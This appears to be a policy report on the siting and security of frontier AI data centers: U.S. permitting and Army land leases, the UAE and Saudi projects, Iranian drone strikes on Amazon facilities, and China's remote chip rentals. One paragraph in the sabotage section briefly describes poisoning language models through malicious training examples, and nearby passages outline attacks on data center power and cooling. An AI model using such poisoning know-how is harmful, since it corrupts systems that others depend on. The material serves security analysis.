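The cost of delay may look small for a site that could take in nearly $200 million a month at full capacity, because the company mostly postpones that income instead of losing it. The model discounts future money at about 6 percent a year, so receiving $10 billion one year late costs about $570 million. That is close to the model's result, which therefore largely reflects the cost of capital. An AI developer could lose much more, because a late cluster can also delay an AI model and drive customers to a rival. The researchers describe this effect, but a cash-flow model of one building can't capture it well.

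The table compares delays with other changes to an American site. The amounts come from the model, and the last column is a judgment about who has the most control.

| Change | Loss of value | Who mainly controls it |
|---|---|---|
| One-year delay | $543 million | Utilities, equipment makers, state and federal regulators |
| Electricity at twice the price | $441 million | Power markets and state regulators |
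| No state tax incentives | $338 million | States |
| Three-month delay | $178 million | Same as for a one-year delay |
| 20 percent tariff on servers assembled in Taiwan | $172 million | Federal government |
| No immediate tax write-off for equipment | $61 million | Congress |

State tax incentives are worth more than five times as much to the site as the federal write-off. A federal tariff on servers could cancel the gain from getting a data center running three months sooner, even if buyers bore only 60 percent of the tariff, the share assumed in the model.

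### How easily the ranking changes

If American projects took a year longer, the United States would fall from second place to fifth in profitability, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India, and it would rank first if they took nine months less. Delays as long as those Fist and Datta feared could therefore make other countries more profitable places to build, which supports part of the argument for building at home.

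But the three countries that would overtake the United States are all democracies outside the Gulf, and two of them, Finland and Canada, are NATO allies. The access claim is weakest for such countries, so a slower American grid could send many clusters abroad without giving adversaries much more access to them.

The gaps are also small enough for other considerations to outweigh them. In the model, 5 percent more income raises the value of an American site by about 8.5 percent, more than twice the UAE's advantage. A company that expected slightly more income in one country might build there despite the wait.

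The main ranking leaves out the 2026 war with Iran, during which Iranian strikes hit data centers in the Gulf. Phillips-Robins and colleagues add two scenarios to show what the war could do to the UAE's position:

| | Short war | Prolonged war |
|---|---|---|
| Delay to construction | 6 months | 1 year |
| Rise in construction costs, excluding computing equipment | 10 percent | 20 percent |
| Annual war insurance, as a share of capital spending | 0.5 percent | 1 percent |
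| Value compared with an American site | 1.7 percent lower | 7.8 percent lower |

Even the short war would put the United States first. The UAE would go from 3.5 percent ahead to 1.7 percent behind, a change about as large as the effect of a one-year delay on an American site. In the prolonged war, the UAE would drop to sixth.

The insurance figures may be too low. By one estimate in the paper, war insurance in the Gulf rose to $5 million for $100 million of coverage after the fighting began. At that price, spending 1 percent of a site's capital cost each year would insure only a fifth of the site. Prices may have fallen since, and the researchers call the scenarios highly uncertain.

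### Where the model falls short

The researchers acknowledge that their hypothetical 100-megawatt site is too small to train frontier models. The Abilene cluster is to use 12 times as much power. Considering larger clusters could help or hurt the United States in the ranking. On-site gas, which helps American companies avoid the wait for a grid connection, becomes harder to rely on at several gigawatts. But larger clusters favor countries with large power systems. A 5-gigawatt cluster running constantly would use about 44 terawatt-hours a year, which is 1 percent of the electricity the United States generates but more than 5 percent of what all the Gulf countries together generated in 2023.

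The estimates of time to power are partly guesswork. For the United States, the researchers started with 20 projects tracked by Epoch AI, which took an average of 13 months with on-site power and 25 months with grid power. They added about five months to each average because waiting times were growing and Epoch may have picked unusually fast projects. They had fewer examples from other countries and report only moderate to low confidence in those estimates, so the two-month gap between the UAE and the United States means little.

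The American figure also assumes a favorable state, such as Texas instead of Massachusetts. It covers only the time after a project has its major permits and a plan for power, which leaves out much of the stage that Trump's Executive Order 14318 tries to shorten. The order could save a company months in that stage, but the model can't be used to tell whether it has.

### What the federal land program has produced

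Federal land offers a more direct test, because the government decides who may build there and on what terms. Under Biden's original timetable, companies would have started construction by January 1, 2026, and finished by the end of 2027.

The Energy Department published a list of 16 possible data center sites in April 2025, about five weeks after Biden's deadline for finding them. On July 24, the day after Trump revoked Biden's order, the department picked four: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, the Paducah site in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. It still hoped to have data centers running by the end of 2027, but it would choose developers through later competitions. The Interior Department, which manages most federal land, was still looking for sites in 2026.

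In 2025, the Air Force began offering land for AI data centers at five bases. One is Edwards Air Force Base in California, whose *Have questions about the solicitation for AI data centers?* lists about 2,000 acres on 50-year leases, with bids due in November and a decision by mid-January. According to Arnold Air Force Base's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Frequently Asked Questions*, the developer would pay for, own and run the data center. The Air Force would receive cash or something of equal value and, in some circumstances, first claim on power from any plant built for the site. In 2026, the Air Force added 12 parcels on three Alaskan bases, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Invites AI Firms to Build up to 12 Data Centers*.

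The Army moved faster. In January 2026, it invited bids for land at Fort Bliss and Fort Hood in Texas, Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, and Fort Bragg in North Carolina. Two months later, it chose companies for two of these bases (*Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers*, 2026). Carlyle, an investment firm, got the exclusive right to negotiate for 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss. CyrusOne, a data center company owned by funds of the investment firms KKR and BlackRock, got the same right for 1,201 acres at Dugway.

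| Site | Developer | Land | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort Bliss, Texas | Carlyle | 1,384 acres | Conditional choice in March 2026; first operation planned for fiscal 2027 |
| Dugway Proving Ground, Utah | CyrusOne | 1,201 acres | Conditional choice in March 2026; first operation planned for fiscal 2029 |
| Five Air Force bases, including Edwards | Open competition | About 2,000 acres at Edwards | Bids invited in 2025 |
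| Three Air Force bases in Alaska | Open competition | 12 parcels | Bids invited in 2026 |
| Nine Army bases | Open competition | Unused parts of the bases | Bids due January 18, 2027 |

Most of the newer base projects had no contract around August 2026, according to 李's *以土地换算力* ("land for computing power"), a Chinese article based on Financial Times reporting. Fiscal 2027 began in October 2026, so Fort Bliss could open before the end of 2027, the date Biden set for full operation. Dugway can't open before October 2028 on the Army's schedule.

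Full operation will take longer. Bidders had to show how they would obtain enough power for a complete data center within five years of signing the lease, according to the consultancy Strategic Partnerships. A company that signed at the end of 2026 could take until late 2031 to obtain that power, four years after Biden's date.

The Army's announcement gives no capacity in megawatts, but 李 puts the investment at about $2 billion per project. Pilz and colleagues estimate that data center buildings cost about $10 billion per gigawatt and that the chips and other hardware in xAI's 300-megawatt Colossus cluster cost $7 billion. At those prices, $2 billion would pay for about 200 megawatts of buildings without chips, or 60 megawatts with them. Either capacity would be small next to Abilene's, although the developers could add more later. Carlyle and CyrusOne don't develop frontier models themselves,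 so how much these sites matter for the access claim depends on their tenants.

Biden wanted leases to protect model weights, but the Army's stated aim in its January notice is "to maximize the financial return" from land it isn't using, according to SAM Daily's *Enhanced use lease for commercial data centers* (2026), a reprint of the notice. The developer must pay at least fair market value, in cash or in kind. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the Army will receive a share of each data center's computing power for weapons and decision-making systems.

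The notice contains no standard for protecting chips or model weights. Any such standard would have to be in the attached sample lease, whose main terms the Army would not negotiate. The law firm Perkins Coie's *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Data Center Development on Federal Land* (2026) notes that leases like these give agencies broader rights to inspect the site than private leases usually do. But an inspector can do little about weak security unless the lease requires something better.

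The Army may come to want stricter terms in its own interest. 李 writes that the Army hopes eventually to combine commercial computing, sensitive military data and power plants on the same campuses, which would put its data near private tenants' systems.

By the summer of 2026, the Army was paying more attention to power generation. In June, it invited companies to build power plants at seven installations (Jamison 2026, *Army Issues RFP for Commercial Power Generation Under Strategic Capital Initiative*). In November, it opened nine bases to developers of power plants and data centers. It prefers projects that combine the two and will consider a power plant alone, but not a data center alone (Wilkins 2026, *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers*).

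The November leases are to last 25 years, half as long as those offered in January, and may be extended. Each site must be able to restore power within an hour of a grid failure and keep it on for at least 14 days, according to *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects* (Cook, 2026). This requirement protects the base against a blackout but does not protect the servers from spies. Fort Hood and Fort Bragg are on the list again, which suggests the January competition had not filled all the land there.

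Companies building on private land have been much quicker. OpenAI's Abilene site had its first 147 megawatts running within 13 months, by one of the Carnegie paper's measures, and the New Carlisle cluster had nearly 500 megawatts running within 18 months. The Army was still asking for bids 22 months after Biden signed his order.

### Power and equipment

Faster permits help only if a site can then get electricity. In 2023, new American power sources took an average of five years to connect to the grid, compared with less than two years from 2000 to 2007. These delays also slow data centers, because a utility without spare capacity can't promise a large new customer hundreds of megawatts. Slow construction of long-distance power lines is another constraint. The country built about 700 miles a year from 2017 to 2021, down from 2,000 a year from 2012 to 2016.

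Equipment is also scarce. Buyers in North America wait more than two years on average, and sometimes as long as five, for a large transformer, the device that changes the voltage of electricity. Before the pandemic the wait was one year. Most large transformers are imported, and uncertainty over tariffs has lengthened the delays.

Many companies avoid the grid at first by generating their own power. xAI's Colossus in Tennessee uses about 460 megawatts of gas turbines, and Meta plans 400 megawatts of on-site power in Ohio. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think American timelines would look more like Germany's without on-site power. They credit the variety of state rules, many of which favor developers. The Abilene site received its first permit for on-site turbines within two weeks of applying.

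On-site gas power is also getting harder to use. Large turbines now take two to three years or more to arrive, and GE Vernova, one of the biggest manufacturers, is sold out through 2028. On-site power usually costs more than grid power, and gas turbines pollute the air nearby. Most companies therefore plan to use it to start early, then switch to the grid.

Some of the shortage comes from how utilities manage the grid. Developers often request more connections than they need, and industry insiders told the Carnegie researchers that two-thirds of data center power requests "vanish" when utilities ask for payment. This is a reason to be wary of forecasts that treat every request as a future data center.

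Grids also have spare capacity outside peak hours. The International Energy Agency estimates that the United States and the European Union could accommodate about 110 gigawatts of new data centers if those sites reduced their demand on the grid 1 percent of the time. That is not far below the 130 gigawatts that Fist and Datta expected AI data centers worldwide to add by 2030. Operators could use batteries during those hours or move work to other regions, although they can't switch off services that customers rely on.

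Texas already does something similar for power plants. Its grid operator connects them before all the line upgrades are complete and limits their output when the lines are full. New projects there connect in two to three years, compared with a typical five to seven elsewhere in the country. Federal regulators have much less authority over the Texas grid than over most others, so it is hard to credit federal policy for the faster connections.

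Federal policy could still help with transformers, turbines and interstate transmission lines. Executive Order 14318 makes projects that supply a data center's parts or power eligible for loans and faster reviews. But a new factory or transmission line takes years to build, and any effect on where companies put their clusters would come even later.

### Local opposition

States that have welcomed data centers could start restricting them. Legislators in several of these states, including Virginia, Georgia and Oklahoma, have proposed bills to block new development, and many cities and counties have considered similar measures. In Congress, Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national moratorium. In June 2026, Phillips-Robins and colleagues doubted that the broadest proposals would pass but saw opposition growing quickly.

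An August 2026 survey by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg center supports them. Cook reports that about three in five American adults opposed new data centers in their area, up sharply in about four months. People under 30 were the most opposed. The critics worry about electricity prices, water and health. Analysts find hostility in both parties.

Opposition in one county doesn't necessarily drive a cluster abroad, because a company can try the next county or another state. American developers have often avoided opposition by choosing friendly states and sites far from large cities. The national share would be at risk if many states closed to developers at once, or if a few important ones did, such as Texas and Virginia.

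Building on federal land only partly frees developers from local constraints. The Army's January notice requires them to obey state and local laws and to avoid conflict with the surrounding community. In November, the Army asked bidders not to draw on aquifers and to prefer sources such as reused industrial water. Veterans for Public Lands, an advocacy group, had called for a pause on data centers on public land shortly before the Army made that offer.

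### How much credit federal policy deserves

The two executive orders on data centers account for almost none of the three-quarters share that the United States held in 2025. Its share was nearly as large in 2019. Pilz and colleagues finished their count in March 2025, two months after Biden's order and four months before Trump's, so the clusters they counted resulted from earlier decisions.

Private investment explains far more than federal policy about where AI clusters get built. The largest American technology companies planned to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026. The two Army projects, at $2 billion each over several years, would together equal 0.6 percent of that one year's planned spending. The companies mostly chose private land in states that offered quick permits, tax breaks and permission to generate power on site.

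Other federal policies have probably mattered more than the land program. Export controls limit China's supply of advanced chips, and therefore its share of the world's clusters. But they don't explain the American lead over other countries. The United States had almost nine-tenths of cluster performance outside China in 2025, although allies such as Germany and Japan could buy the same chips.

Trump's permitting changes could have more influence on clusters that open in 2027 or later. If the changes saved a typical project nine months, they could move the United States from second to first in the Carnegie ranking, though some of the extra clusters might have come anyway. The orders may also have reassured investors, an effect that these counts and models can't measure. On the evidence up to 2026, companies would have built most of these frontier clusters in the United States without the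 orders, so the orders have probably kept few model weights from going abroad.

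## Case reports: attacks on data centers and the Gulf projects

Federal orders have probably kept few clusters from being built abroad, and the largest one that American companies are helping to build outside the United States is in Abu Dhabi. The access claim should be strongest in the Gulf, because the governments there are not democracies, the UAE had to promise to cut its AI ties with China, and Iran has attacked data centers in the region several times since March 2026.

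### The May 2025 agreements

Trump announced AI agreements with the UAE and Saudi Arabia during his Gulf tour in May 2025. The biggest project was the UAE-US AI Campus, a 5-gigawatt site covering 10 square miles of Abu Dhabi, with Stargate UAE as its first gigawatt. G42 is building the campus and will operate it with several American companies, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025).

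The deal would also let the UAE import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, according to *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025), a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). If each chip needs 3 kilowatts, as at Abilene, a year's imports would use 1.5 gigawatts, and the UAE could fill the campus in a little over three years. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have capped most sales to the country at the equivalent of about 50,000 Nvidia H100s through 2027.

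In return, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American data centers, The Straits Times reports. The UAE also promised to keep the chips from being diverted, and the two governments said they would tighten checks on who uses them. They reserved the campus for the largest American cloud companies and other approved cloud providers. These terms mainly address smuggling and rental. Egan noted in July 2025 that officials were still working out the details, including the security measures.

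The Saudi agreement consisted mostly of deals between companies, worth more than $80 billion in cross-border investment. The main builder is Humain, a company backed by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. The Middle East Institute's *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans* gives Humain's target as 1.9 gigawatts by 2030. Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues report in *Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war* that by September 2026, Humain was planning more than 6 gigawatts and trying to raise an initial $2.5 billion. Pilz and colleagues estimate that the buildings alone, without chips, cost $10 billion per gigawatt, so $2.5 billion would pay for a quarter of a gigawatt.

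The Gulf projects are so far much smaller than the governments announced. In December 2026, G42's data center company, Khazna, finished two buildings at the UAE–US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi that will supply its first 200 megawatts, or 4 percent of the planned total (Nagraj 2026, in *UAE–US AI Campus*). The site still has to be tested before normal operation, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. In Saudi Arabia, Amazon has promised up to 50 megawatts by 2028.

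OpenAI has pulled back from other foreign Stargate sites, but it seems committed to this one. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reports that the company signed agreements in Abu Dhabi in November on energy, investment and government use of AI. The project still depends on American tenants. Winston Ma, an AI investor and professor at New York University, told Fattah and colleagues that without long-term commitments from Western cloud companies, the Gulf's largest projects could become "high-tech real estate with empty servers".

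### Chips without licenses

In July 2026, the Commerce Department gave up much of its advance control over chip sales to the UAE. Its rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), in the Federal Register, lets three groups receive advanced AI chips there without a license:

- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces;
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries;
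- G42 and its cloud business, Core42, until April 6, 2027.

G42 and Core42 must become American companies by that date or apply to keep their exemption. Other buyers in the UAE, including state-owned Emirati companies, still need a license. The older bans on particular users and uses remain.

When a company applies for a license, American officials can examine the sale before the chips leave. Without an application, they have to rely on records, inspections and the host's cooperation. The Bureau of Industry and Security has an export control officer in the UAE to help local authorities catch smugglers. But unlike the AI Diffusion Rule, the rule sets no cap on chips and no security conditions for model weights. The risk of diversion now depends much more on whether the United States can trust the Emirati government, which is one of the approved buyers.

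### The strikes on Amazon's data centers

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, starting the war. On March 1, Iranian drones hit two data centers in the UAE owned by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, and a strike in Bahrain damaged a third. AWS reported structural damage, power failures and water damage from firefighting, according to Fortune's *Iran’s revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026).

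Banks, payment systems and delivery apps across the region stopped working properly. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reports that AWS warned of a "prolonged" recovery. AWS services in the region were still disrupted in September. Kahn's *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026) reports that observers believe these were the first deliberate air strikes on data centers in any war.

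Iran's Fars News Agency said the Bahrain strike was meant "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* says it is unclear how the attack would have revealed this, and suggests that Iran more likely suspected the US or another enemy was using the sites. American forces use AWS, and they reportedly used Anthropic's Claude, which runs on it, during the war. But the Defense Department generally requires cloud companies to keep its data in the United States or on its own bases, and there is no public evidence that these three sites did military work.

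It is also unclear whether Iran meant to hit the Bahrain site. AWS said a drone landed nearby, while Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* attributes the damage to debris from a drone that was shot down. The two strikes in the UAE look more deliberate. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, calls it "highly likely" that Iran aimed at those sites, because its drones had been fairly precise and a data center is a large target.

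Iran then threatened other American technology companies in the region, including Microsoft, Google and Apple. A day after one threat, it hit an Amazon site in Bahrain again, according to Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain*. In April, the Revolutionary Guard released a video threatening the "complete and utter annihilation" of Stargate UAE if the United States attacked Iranian civilian infrastructure (The Next Web, *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI’s $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi*, 2026). The video included a map of the site, which is near an air base that hosts American troops.

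Iran did not carry out that threat, but in July it fired missiles at two Amazon data centers in Zallaq and Askar, Bahrain. Satellite images showed damage at both, according to OODA Loop's *Amazon Data Centers Hit in Iran Strikes, Satellite Images Show*. A Guard spokesman called the target "a major information-processing asset of the enemy".

The March strikes destroyed equipment and interrupted services, but they gave no adversary access to a model. An attack could help a thief indirectly, for example if a company rushed copies of its weights to another site or let in repair crews without the usual checks. AWS urged customers to copy their data to other regions, but no public report connects the strikes to a theft.

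A few strikes proved that cheap drones can put a commercial data center out of action for months. Because the strikes all came from one country in one war, they can't be used to estimate how often such attacks will happen. They are even weaker evidence about whether foreign clusters are easier to steal from than American ones. The damaged buildings were ordinary cloud data centers, and no comparable American sites faced the same attacker.

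### How the UAE has responded

The strikes have already changed the Abu Dhabi project. Six people familiar with the plans told Reuters that the UAE was revising them, and four of them said the campus would probably become a network of data centers around the country. Two people said the first phase would go ahead much as planned. Officials were considering air defenses, blast-resistant concrete and underground buildings, and might put the most sensitive data inside mountains. G42 said the campus was progressing as planned.

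A company that sells walls and armor for servers estimates that they would add 5 to 7 percent to the cost of a data center. Air defenses would cost extra, and Brookings doubts that any of these measures would reliably stop a long campaign by swarms of cheap drones. Attackers can also cut off a data center's customers without hitting the building, by damaging submarine cables. Seventeen of these cables run through the Red Sea, where Yemen's Houthi movement renewed its threats during the war.

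Spreading a campus across several sites makes it harder to destroy but could make the model weights easier to steal. If each site serves customers with the same model, each needs its own copy of the weights and its own guards and technicians. The SL5 Task Force's draft design puts each weight enclave in a single facility, which is an easier target for a missile. A company in a war zone therefore has to weigh protection against attack against protection against theft, while a company in Ohio can give more weight to preventing espionage.

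Local investors have kept investing in the Gulf, but an adviser to data center companies told Fattah and colleagues that international investors were divided, with some preferring to wait. The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, may therefore be premature in judging that Iran's attempt to frighten investors away did not work.

### Brookings' four risks

Brookings lists four kinds of risk in putting frontier clusters abroad. Its main concern is sites where companies develop new models, including sites that run existing models for research. The table's last column is a judgment about the access claim, which the Brookings paper doesn't test.

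| Risk | Example | Could it give an adversary access? |
|---|---|---|
| Theft and other compromise of the system | A spy copies model weights or secretly watches the system | Yes, although sabotage of the same system would not |
| Host-country law | A government orders a company to disclose data | Only if the host is an adversary or shares what it gets |
| Dependency | A host threatens to shut down a cluster during a dispute | Not directly, but the host could demand access as its price |
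| Physical attack | A drone destroys the cooling equipment | No |

So only theft and covert access are directly relevant to the access claim. The other risks are good reasons to build in the United States, but mostly because they relate to the other two aims in Biden's order, military missions and independence from foreign infrastructure.

Dependency would build up slowly. Brookings compares it to the world's reliance on Taiwan for advanced chips, which grew out of decades of sensible business decisions and is now very hard to undo. The researchers don't expect AI clusters to become that concentrated, but they warn that the United States might have to take on new defense commitments to protect clusters it couldn't quickly replace.

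The Gulf would keep some influence even if every cluster were in the United States, because state-backed investors in the region have large stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX. In July 2026, MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm, raised $49 billion for AI deals, and by November Gulf funds were reportedly discussing a share in an OpenAI financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. An investor that large may be able to ask for information or favorable terms wherever the servers are. Biden's revoked lease terms would have let the government limit such an investor's role, but only at federal sites.

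### Sabotage on American soil

American clusters are out of range of the drones that hit the UAE, but they have many of the same weak points. Chillers, transformers and backup generators often stand outdoors, and an attacker who disables enough of them can shut down a data center without damaging the chips. Kahn notes that fences, cameras and access controls protect against a person on the ground, not an attack from the air. An attacker may not need long-range weapons. In June 2025, Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia in trucks and used them against air bases thousands of kilometers from the front.

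Damaged power equipment can take longer to replace than damaged servers, since most large transformers are imported and take years to arrive. In April 2013, gunmen fired rifles at the Metcalf substation near San Jose, California, and damaged 17 transformers. The utility rerouted power and avoided a large blackout, but a gigawatt cluster that depends on one substation might have no other source of power. Carnegie estimates that 100 megawatts brings in nearly $200 million a month. At that rate, a 1-gigawatt cluster would lose almost $12 billion in income if it stood idle for six months. Companies can reduce that risk by keeping spare transformers and running on-site power plants.

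An attacker can also damage power and cooling systems from abroad, through a hidden flaw in a Chinese-made component or over a network. Cyber intrusions leave less evidence of who was responsible than missiles do. Researchers at the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratory, a US government weapons laboratory, included such attacks in a model of AI competition between two countries. Help Net Security's account of their work also describes foreign information campaigns that could stir up local opposition to data centers. The model is qualitative, so it lists ways to weaken a rival without estimating how likely each is to succeed.

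They left one cheap method, data poisoning, for later work. An attacker can corrupt a language model during training by adding malicious examples to its data, and other research found that the number needed stays nearly constant regardless of the data set's size. Building clusters in the United States doesn't prevent this, because companies collect training data from all over the world.

Concentrating computing power at a few sites makes sabotage more worthwhile. One attack on the New Carlisle cluster could disable more computing power than attacks on every major AI data center publicly reported in Europe. The Special Compute Zones that Fist and Datta proposed would increase this concentration. Strong protection against theft also works best at a few isolated sites, so a policy designed to prevent theft could give saboteurs better targets.

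The best-documented plot against an American data center was domestic. In 2021, the Justice Department charged Seth Aaron Pendley, a Texas man, with planning to blow up an Amazon data center in Ashburn, Virginia. He hoped to knock out much of the internet, but the explosives supplier he met was working undercover for the FBI. A judge sentenced him to ten years in prison. The case supports the idea that American police can protect data centers in the United States, at least against an amateur who discusses his plans with others, but a trained foreign team would be much harder to stop.

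Military use could also change a cluster's legal status in wartime. Under the law of armed conflict, a data center becomes a lawful target if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring the attacker a definite military advantage. Just Security's lawyers explain that the United States treats the whole of such a building as a military target, even if most of its servers do civilian work. The military use has to be current or planned, so having trained a military model there in the past isn't enough.

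Under the Army's plan to take a share of the computing power at data centers on its bases, a commercial tenant could end up in a building that is a lawful target because weapons software also runs there. The law is the same for buildings in the United States as for those in the UAE.

### Whether better security invites sabotage

A rival that can't steal a decisive AI system has more reason to disable it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, gives the best-known account of this motive. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was then running the data company Scale AI.

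Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a standoff they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They reason that no great power will do nothing while a rival builds AI far more capable than any human. The rival could dominate every other state if it kept control of the system, and everyone would be in danger if it lost control. Other states therefore have a reason to stop the project before it succeeds, whichever outcome they expect.

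"Superintelligence Strategy" describes how a state could begin with espionage and covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and finally bomb a rival's data centers. The paper argues that the threat already exists, because large clusters are hard to hide and fairly easy to damage. It recommends that governments make the standoff more stable, for example by being clear about what would provoke an attack and by building data centers far from cities.

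Critics doubt that the comparison to nuclear deterrence holds. A missile launch is easy to see, but Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that governments can't reliably tell how close a rival is to superintelligence, so they could miss a breakthrough that needed little compute or attack because of a false alarm. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney add in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that there is no clear red line and that sabotage might only delay a project. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence can work without perfect information.

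The critics' objections cast more doubt on the hope that MAIM would keep the peace than on the motive to attack. A government that wrongly believes its rival is about to win could still attack, and poor information makes that mistake more likely.

Theft and sabotage can substitute for each other, which complicates the access claim. A state that regularly steals the newest American models has less reason to destroy the clusters that make them. Schneider suggested to Fist that China might turn to sabotage if the United States stopped the thefts while its lead kept growing. Weights still need guarding, since stolen weights can do harm for years, but clusters also need protection against sabotage.

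Being on American territory gives a data center some protection, because bombing one in Texas would be a direct attack on a nuclear-armed state. China would have to expect a much stronger response than Iran could expect for hitting a building in Bahrain. This deterrent is weaker against hacking or a fire with no obvious culprit. Iran's strikes are poor evidence for or against MAIM, because Iran was retaliating in a war that had already started and wasn't trying to stop a superintelligence project.

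### Building with other countries

Several groups accept many of these dangers and still want the United States to build abroad. They disagree about which countries to trust and what to put there.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that democracies should build together because no single country, not even the United States, can supply all the power, land, money and materials that AI will need. They also fear that authoritarian governments would use a lead in AI for repression and hide dangerous failures. Under their plan, democracies would speed up approvals for one another's projects, share security research and agree on how to report accidents. They want a larger share of the world's construction to happen in democracies, without increasing its overall pace.

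Building clusters in allied democracies as well as at home has two advantages over building only at home for keeping AI from adversaries. Most democratic allies have little reason to give American model weights to China, and spreading out the sites would leave fewer irreplaceable targets. The main drawbacks are that clusters in Britain or South Korea take much longer to start running, and that each new host country increases exposure by adding another legal system and another workforce to vet.

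Egan, writing for CNAS, proposes that the United States keep frontier training among itself and its closest allies, with Britain and Australia as trusted partners. American companies would supply less powerful clusters to countries such as the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Brazil and India. She argues that if those countries can get American chips and cloud services, they will have less reason to turn to China, and Washington will have more say in how they use AI. She also wants stronger enforcement of export controls, since smugglers have already supplied China with advanced chips.

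The main difficulty is keeping partners below the frontier. At the rate of algorithmic progress that Egan cites, two years from now a cluster one-eighth as powerful could train a model as good as today's best. The Gulf projects are also large. Stargate UAE's planned gigawatt would roughly match the biggest American cluster of November 2026, so it would be below the frontier only if American sites had grown well beyond that by the time it was finished. Egan herself wants safeguards to ensure that Gulf states don't overtake the United States.

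The Trump administration argues that the UAE is an ally worth rewarding. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cites the country's support for the American campaign against Iran, its commitment to preventing the misuse of American technology, and its promise to match its AI investments at home with investments in American AI infrastructure. If the UAE keeps that promise, a cluster in Abu Dhabi helps pay for one in the United States instead of replacing it. In *Iranian Attacks Need Not Change the Gulf's AI Ambitions* (2026), Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute rejects calls to move AI work out of the Gulf after the Iranian strikes.

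The bargain also gives Washington some continuing leverage, because G42 has to satisfy American officials again by April 2027 or lose its exemption, and American companies will operate Stargate UAE. But a country can be a loyal military partner and still have smugglers, disloyal officials or poorly guarded servers. The administration's reasons are better evidence of the UAE's intentions than of its ability to keep Chinese spies out of a data center.

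Brookings researchers would decide case by case which assets and workloads can go to which countries, and under what conditions. This approach fits the access claim better than a general preference for building in the United States, because what an adversary could gain varies by cluster. A site in Abu Dhabi that runs only open-weight models has no weights worth stealing, although its chips still need guarding. An unreleased frontier model can stay in one American building with little disadvantage to its developer. The best closed models already on sale are harder to place, because customers in the Gulf want them and serving them locally means storing a copy there.

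The Brookings paper only sets out the questions. Its researchers plan to develop a framework for answering them by about May 2027, a month after G42's exemption is due to expire. OpenAI may have to decide which models to run in Abu Dhabi before then, because the first two buildings there are already finished.

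## Observed access: how adversaries get powerful AI without entering an American cluster

Chinese companies already use powerful AI without breaking into anyone's data center. They rent American chips remotely, buy or smuggle them, train models on the outputs of American models, and release their own models, which are only months behind the best on the market. These routes are better documented than the theft of weights because many of the deals are legal and some of the illegal ones have led to criminal charges.

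### Renting chips abroad

Most of the chips that Chinese companies rent are in third countries. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, describes several cases. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, has used about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center to train AI for finance and science. In December 2025, Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion to use 15,000 Blackwell B200 chips. Alibaba and ByteDance, which created TikTok, seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Chinese customers have reserved much of the new computing power there for five to seven years.

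A friendly host government doesn't prevent such deals. Norway is a NATO ally with little reason to help China, yet ByteDance gained access to more than 2,000 B200s there, according to *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026). ByteDance rented the chips from Nscale, a British cloud company, through a Singaporean subsidiary, Spring. Spring provided 73 percent of Nscale's revenue in 2025, but Nscale did not mention ByteDance when it filed to sell shares in the United States.

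The total is uncertain but large. In October 2026, the Russian trade site ServerNews relayed an estimate from the South China Morning Post that China would have remote access to computing power equal to 1 million Nvidia H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure already exceeds the roughly 760,000 at the largest single site Epoch AI had counted by May.

Much of this computing power probably runs ordinary commercial services rather than work for the Chinese state, but Tan counts at least 11 entities linked to the state that have sought restricted American technology through foreign clouds. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that the Bureau of Industry and Security began mapping the rentals in August 2026, after the release of the Chinese model Kimi K3 drew attention to them.

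### Renting chips in the United States

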